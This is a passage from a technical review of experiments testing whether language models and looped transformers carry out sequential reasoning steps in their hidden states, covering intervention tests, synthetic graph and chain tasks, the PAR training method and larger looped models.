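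A more exact test changed one intermediate result. In Walt's walking problem, the first result is 24 and the answer is 41 − (4 + 24) = 13. The researchers would look for another problem with the same answer but a different first result, say 20. They replaced the original second block with that problem's second block and regenerated the third and fourth. If the model continues the calculation from the new value, it should answer 41 − (4 + 20) = 17, which is the answer to neither problem. In two sets of 120 problems, the model gave the predicted answer 75% and 80% of the time. It did so only 0.8% of the time when the researchers made the same replacement only in what the answer pass received, without regenerating the later blocks.

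This test gives much better evidence of sequential work than a removal test, and it is the check that was missing for Llama with CODI. The later blocks clearly continue from a value in the second block. The problems were probably easier than average, since the model kept the right answer on 82.5% to 87.5% of them in control runs. The test also doesn't show that GSM8K requires this sequence, because the one-pass version solves about half of the problems. Accuracy was about 11 points higher with sequential generation, but the model also trained for another three epochs, so the extra steps may not account for the whole gain.

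### What the answer loses

If a model can't attend to the prompt while it answers, the intermediate steps must contain everything it needs from the prompt, including details that required no reasoning. With the prompt blocked, Liang and Pan's CODI model would also have to store the prompt's last number in its latent steps, which would use up capacity without adding sequential work.

Multiple-choice questions show the difficulty clearly. When Viteri and colleagues removed the question, the largest loss was 13 points on MMLU, where the chain may have to include the options as well as the reasoning. Wang and colleagues left the options visible for multiple-choice questions, and the statement to be judged visible for true-or-false questions. *HybridThinker* (2026), which saves memory by replacing finished reasoning steps with compressed summaries, keeps the stored states of the question throughout.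 The summaries therefore don't have to preserve the question, but the model can still answer directly from it.

Blocking access to the question lowered CALR's accuracy only slightly. It scored 62.1% on GSM8K with the reader that never sees the question and 63.8% with the model that does. The reader scored 96.7% when it received vectors made from the correct written solution, so CALR's 32 vectors can hold enough information. Most of the errors therefore come from generating the vectors, and letting the model see the question again when it answers does little to correct them.

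The training also seems to have left CALR unable to answer directly. With the question visible and the latents deleted, it scored 0.8%, compared with 26.2% for a model trained to answer immediately. Deleting the latents therefore lowers CALR's score by about 63 points, while CALR with its latents scores about 38 points higher than the immediate-answer model. The 63-point drop measures how much CALR depends on its latents, but the 38-point gain is a better estimate of how much they help.

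## Looped models on tasks with a known number of steps

CALR's tests followed one changed value through the later latent blocks, but nobody knows how many sequential steps a GSM8K problem requires. An experimenter can set that number in a synthetic task, and can also set the number of loops in a looped model, which passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. If each loop performs one step, the model should solve a five-step problem with five loops but not with four.

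Removing loops also avoids two drawbacks of deleting latent steps. The sequence keeps all its positions, and training with varying numbers of loops includes cases where the model must answer after only a few. But a loop can contain several layers, and even one layer can perform many operations in parallel, so a loop may carry out more than one step of the task unless the design prevents it.

### One link per loop

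*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* describes a March 2026 experiment with a model that loops a single layer and has about 200,000 parameters. The task is to determine whether a directed graph contains a path from one given node to another. Training used five to eight loops on paths of one to five hops. On problems with up to eight hops, the model was nearly always right if it had at least as many loops as the path had hops. With one loop too few, its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

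This sharp drop is caused by a mask that lets each node's position attend only to itself and to the positions of directly linked nodes. Suppose the path runs from S through A, B and C to R. Information about S reaches A in the first loop, B in the second, C in the third and R in the fourth. The model's answer depends only on the final states of S and R, so three loops are too few to determine whether the path exists.

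The loops are therefore necessary for the task in this architecture, however the model is trained. Without the mask, a transformer could in principle cover eight hops in three rounds of pointer doubling. So the drop confirms that the mask works, but it doesn't show that a model without the mask would take one hop at a time.

The model learned a rule that works on longer paths, since it solved eight-hop problems after training on problems with at most five hops. An ordinary transformer with several times as many parameters scored 77% at six hops and did no better than chance from eight hops on. The looped model failed at ten hops even with 20 loops. A version with wider hidden states scored 84% at ten hops, so the failure came from the width rather than too few loops.

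The mask also makes shortcuts easy to detect. Training normally scored only the answer after the last loop. The table shows what happened in the wider model when the loss also covered the answers after earlier loops:

| What the loss covered | 12-hop problems, after one loop | 10-hop problems, with enough loops |
|---|---|---|
| Last loop only | 50.0% | 84% |
| Last loop, plus a 10% weight on the average over all loops | 69.4% | 50% |
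| Average over all loops | 65.4% | 51% |

After one loop, the end of a 12-hop path can't hold information about its start. Accuracy above 50% must therefore come from another cue, perhaps the number of links in the graph. Training the model to answer before it could have traced the path rewarded it for using such cues, and it then failed to learn 10-hop paths.

### Boolean expressions without a mask

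The same paper also trained a looped model to evaluate nested expressions such as "not (true and (false or true))". Every position in this model can attend to every other, though the position encoding favours nearby ones. After training on up to eight levels of nesting, the model scored above 90% at 14 levels with enough loops. Accuracy rose gradually as loops were added, with no jump from guessing to near-perfect. The paper attributes this to one loop being able to combine values several levels apart, though less reliably than several loops can.

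An ordinary transformer with about six times as many parameters scored 97% on the deeper expressions, compared with 95% for the looped model, so these problems don't require loops. In a third task, the model had to combine family relations from shuffled sentences. On problems with five relations, it reached 69.8% accuracy with one loop and only 81.7% with twelve. Without a mask, we can't infer how many loops a model needs from the number of steps in the problem.

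### Learning to follow longer chains

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (April 2026), Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues studied how a looped model answers questions by chaining facts it has memorised. A two-hop question might ask for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", but the training data used 2,000 artificial facts linking 200 entities through ten relations. The model looped a block of four layers. Training began with two-hop questions and added the next length whenever the model answered 95% of new questions of the current length correctly.

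Models trained with more loops learned longer chains. They learned chains of two or three hops with a single pass through the block, 13 hops with six loops, and 16 with eight. Varying the number of loops at random between two and eight during training took the model past 20 hops. Eight loops of four layers make 32 layers in sequence, or two layers per hop. We would expect this steady rate if the model looked up one fact after another. Combining relations in pairs could cover far more hops with the same number of layers.

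As with star graphs, the hard part was discovering the procedure, and most of the training went into the shortest chains. The model with varying loops needed over 1.3 million updates to learn chains of up to four hops. Each further hop up to the nineteenth took a few thousand more, and the model passed 90% on 20, 21 and 22 hops within 8,000 updates each. A model that had already learned 20 hops passed 90% on 21-hop questions within 50 updates when trained only on those questions.

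The best evidence that the loops matter comes from running a trained model for more loops than it was trained with. With the number of loops used in training, the models struggled on chains longer than those they had learned. With extra loops, the eight-loop model went from solving chains of 16 hops to solving chains of 24. This test leaves the weights unchanged and avoids the problems of inserting noise or zeros. The gain appeared only in models trained with more than four loops. After a certain number of loops, the correct answer's lead over the next-highest-scoring answer began to shrink, and performance could get worse.

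Loops can also help without adding depth. In another experiment, 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-hop question during training. An ordinary eight-layer model never learned to combine these facts, while a four-layer block looped twice could combine some of them. The ordinary model retrieved the first fact, but only in its last layers, apparently too late to look up the second. The looped model runs the layers that store the facts a second time. The multi-hop post suggested the same advantage for GPT-6 Astra's repeated layers.

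Models trained on an earlier version of the data learned a shortcut. After training on up to 40 hops, they did well on 80, but when Kohli and colleagues replaced hidden states in a 60-hop problem, only those near the last few relations had much effect on the answer. In that dataset, the last relations often led to the same entity regardless of the earlier steps. Kohli and colleagues then made every relation a permutation, which always takes different entities to different results, so the whole chain matters.

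### Correct answers without the expected steps

In *Beyond the Training Horizon* (September 2026), Liang, Jin and Pan examined when such shortcuts arise. They trained small models on problems with up to 11 steps and tested them on longer ones. Some models used Kohli and colleagues' design, and others used an older design that runs one loop per input token and adds the prompt back in at every loop.

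One task was the modular arithmetic from Liang and Pan's study of CODI. With modulus 50, the older design solved longer problems, but most of the early intermediate results were barely readable in its hidden states. They became clear only near the end. In the second task, Kohli and colleagues' design correctly followed longer chains of table lookups, even though many of the intermediate states were hard to read.

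In both tasks, different values can merge, so, as with CODI, the model doesn't need every early result. Merging also seems to make longer problems easier to solve. The older design handled longer problems for all five composite moduli but only one of the three prime moduli. However, Liang and colleagues read the hidden states through the model's own output layer, which would miss values stored in another form.

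On chains of facts whose relations were permutations, the models did go through the expected steps. In the older design, the position just before the answer held the current entity, and each loop applied the next relation to it. To test this, the researchers replaced the hidden state at that position with the one from a different problem. At the fourteenth hop, one model applied the next relation from the original problem to the other problem's entity in 94% of cases. Changing one intermediate value therefore changed the next value to match. This kind of evidence is missing for the 8 and the 16 in Llama with CODI.

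A model can also lose the ability to use a value that can still be decoded from its state. In Kohli and colleagues' design, the model could compute the next entity from one it had just computed, but not from the same entity after further loops. The right entity could still be decoded from the older state 96.9% of the time, but the probability of the correct next entity fell from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding the average difference between new and old states raised that probability back to 0.70. Finding the right entity with a classifier would therefore not establish whether the model can still compute the next one from it.

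Extra loops didn't prevent failure on very long chains. The older design answered 66% of problems with 19 relations correctly, but none of the 64 problems with 29, even though it ran one loop per token. On the 29-relation problems, its first error came at around the eighth hop on average, well within the length of the training problems. When the researchers copied in the running state from a shorter version of the same problem, accuracy on the next hop rose from 5.5% to 83.6% across hops 12 to 19. The model could still apply the relations, but its running state had deteriorated in the longer prompt.

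### What one loop computes

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, October 2026) looked at single loops, using a task much like the pointer puzzle. The prompt lists the arrows of a 16-node cycle in scrambled order, then gives a starting node and a number of hops between 1 and 15. The training loss never covered the nodes along the way.

They first compared models with the same number of layers in sequence. A four-layer block looped eight times solved the task in all five training runs, while an ordinary 32-layer model, with eight times as many parameters, solved it in none. But at a lower learning rate the ordinary model succeeded in four of five runs, so looping made the procedure easier to learn but wasn't necessary. Depth mattered too, since no model with eight or fewer layers in sequence succeeded.

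The researchers then trained a classifier on the hidden states just before the answer to find out when each node along the path became readable. On eight-hop problems, the looped models progressed at different rates:

| Layers in the block | Loops | Progress along the eight hops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | About one hop per loop in two of three runs, finished by loop 12 |
| 4 | 8 | About one hop per loop, with a slow start and a later loop that covers two |
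| 8 | 4 | Several hops per loop, finished in loop 4 |

The amount of work done in one loop therefore varies between models. The three models differ much less in layers per hop, with each using roughly three or four. The model with four loops solved the eight-hop task in every run, so one loop can do more than one step.

The ordinary 32-layer model reached its answers differently. In one four-hop example, no node after the start was readable in the first 25 layers, and all of them became readable between layers 26 and 30. The classifier looked only at the position before the answer, so the earlier layers may have been joining arrows at other positions. Even in a looped model, one run with 16 loops answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly although hops 2 to 7 never became readable. Merging can't explain this, because no two nodes on a cycle lead to the same node.

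Sesodia and colleagues tested whether the model uses the hidden states they had read. They copied these states between two prompts with the same arrows but different starting nodes. In two of three runs on six-hop problems, copying the states after the second of eight loops made the model give the other prompt's answer every time. In the third run, copying had this effect only from the sixth loop onward.

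This shows that the copied states determine the answer, but not that they hold only the current node. A stricter version copied the state from one prompt into another with different arrows. If the state held only the current node, the model should continue from that node along the new arrows. It did so more often than chance in only one of five runs, and then at most 19% of the time. The state may represent the node in a form that depends on the original list of arrows, or it may already contain some of the later path. Liang and colleagues' swaps are stronger evidence of step-by-step work, because the next entity changed as predicted.

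### Tying each loop to a step

Progress-aligned recurrence (PAR) specifies how work is divided between loops, which final-answer training leaves open. In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looped the middle eight layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with 24 layers. They retrained the whole model on the S5 word problem, which requires tracking five items in five boxes as a list of moves rearranges them.

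For a problem with d moves, the model runs d loops. After loop k, it has to predict the contents of the requested box after the first k moves. If sₖ is the hidden state after loop k and zₖ is the correct item at that stage, the loss is

L = −Σₖ log P(zₖ | sₖ)

To save memory, training covers only the last eight loops of each problem. PAR also rescales the hidden state after every loop so that its magnitude stays what it was after the first:

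sₖ ← sₖ × rms(s₁) / rms(sₖ)

Here rms is the root mean square of the numbers in the vector. Without this correction, small changes in magnitude could build up over hundreds of loops and push the states outside the range the layers can handle.

Both parts turned out to matter. The models in this table trained on up to 16 moves and took a test with 256, where guessing scores 20%:

| What each loop had to predict | Rescaling | Accuracy in each run |
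|---|---|---|
| Final answer, at every loop | Yes | 21%, 21% |
| Final answer, at the last loop only | No | 15% |
| Final answer, at the last loop only | Yes | 26%, 19%, 36% |
| State after k moves | No | 20% |
| State after k moves | Yes | 100%, 100%, 99% |

The first row agrees with the graph experiment, where scoring the final answer at every loop also stopped the model from handling longer problems. PAR scores intermediate loops too, but scores each one only on what it should have computed by then. LOTUS doesn't tie its step targets to particular loops.

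In a harder test, the model had to give the contents of all five boxes. After training on up to 32 moves, PAR averaged 95.5% across six runs on problems with 512 moves. The same base model trained to write out every state scored 100% at 32 moves, 35.6% at 64 and 0.8% at 512, the same as guessing. Written steps give the model as much serial depth as it needs, so its low scores must come from failing to extend the procedure to longer inputs.

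A model trained with PAR's loss could work out each state afresh instead of building on the previous loop, because it receives features of the prompt again at every loop. This is unlikely at long lengths. Models limited to one pass were close to guessing at 32 moves, only twice the training length, so a single loop working afresh could hardly give the right state after 256. Swapping an intermediate state would check this directly, but Wang and colleagues report no such test. The result also doesn't show that 512 moves need 512 loops, since combining moves in pairs would take only nine rounds.

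A model's ability to solve a task in one pass can keep it from learning to solve the task step by step. In another experiment, on the related A5 task, Wang and colleagues started PAR from a model that could already solve problems of up to 16 moves in one pass. The model kept its one-pass method and never learned to advance one move per loop, so it failed on problems only slightly longer than those in training. When PAR started from the original pretrained model instead, it handled problems 16 times as long as those in training.

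The trained model also has to stop at the right time. At 512 moves, its answers are correct after loop 512 but wrong a few loops later. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the model to signal when it has finished. With this signal it scored 92.9%, compared with 93.2% when the researchers supplied the correct number of loops.

PAR normally needs the correct state after every move, which a program can generate for boxes but not for most real problems. A variant avoids these labels. It cuts the problem off after k moves and uses the model's own answer to the shorter problem as the target for loop k. The best version scored 85% on problems with 256 moves after training on problems with up to 16.

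Results were less consistent in larger models. On the same test, the 1.5-, 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models averaged 72%, 58% and 81% over three runs, though each reached 100% in at least one run. On graph reachability without the mask, PAR had trouble beyond about 13 hops after training on five, and other training methods went slightly further. Wang and colleagues argue that this search expands in several directions at once, so there is no single correct state for each loop to predict.

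### From purpose-built to pretrained models

These experiments show that a transformer can learn to do sequential work in its hidden states, even on problems longer than any in its training data. But each task repeats one kind of operation, and most of the models have fewer than 30 million parameters. PAR starts from a pretrained language model, but retrains all of its weights on a narrow task with a target for each loop. It therefore shows what such a model can learn, but doesn't test what the model does after ordinary training on text.

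Ordinary text provides no such targets. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, prove that loops can take over steps that a model would otherwise write out, even in general-purpose computation. They conjecture, but haven't tested, that pretraining may not teach this, because predicting the next word doesn't directly supervise the steps between words.

The evidence on large looped models is mixed. Sesodia and colleagues cite an earlier study that found little sign of a loop-by-loop chain in Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter looped model. They note that the study read Huginn's states through its output layers and trained no classifiers. When they applied this method to their own models, it showed the current node at each loop in only one run for each loop count, so it could have missed a chain in Huginn. Huginn's training also varies the number of loops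 and passes gradients through only the last eight, which may discourage a fixed sequence of steps.

More loops improve Huginn's answers up to a point. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation for a short passage, Le and colleagues cite scores of 58.5% with 8 loops, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32. Nobody knows how many sequential steps a HellaSwag question needs, so the small gain after 16 loops could mean the later loops do little or that the questions don't require them.

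Comparisons at equal depth suggest that looping affects more than the number of steps available. Le and colleagues describe two language models that Saunshi and colleagues trained on the same amount of text, one with 24 separate layers and one with 12 layers run twice. The looped model scored 34.3% on mathematical word problems, against 29.3% for the ordinary one, but was worse at predicting text. Both models run 24 layers in sequence, so extra serial depth can't explain the looped model's higher math score. A looped model with four layers run six times scored 4.5 points below the ordinary one.
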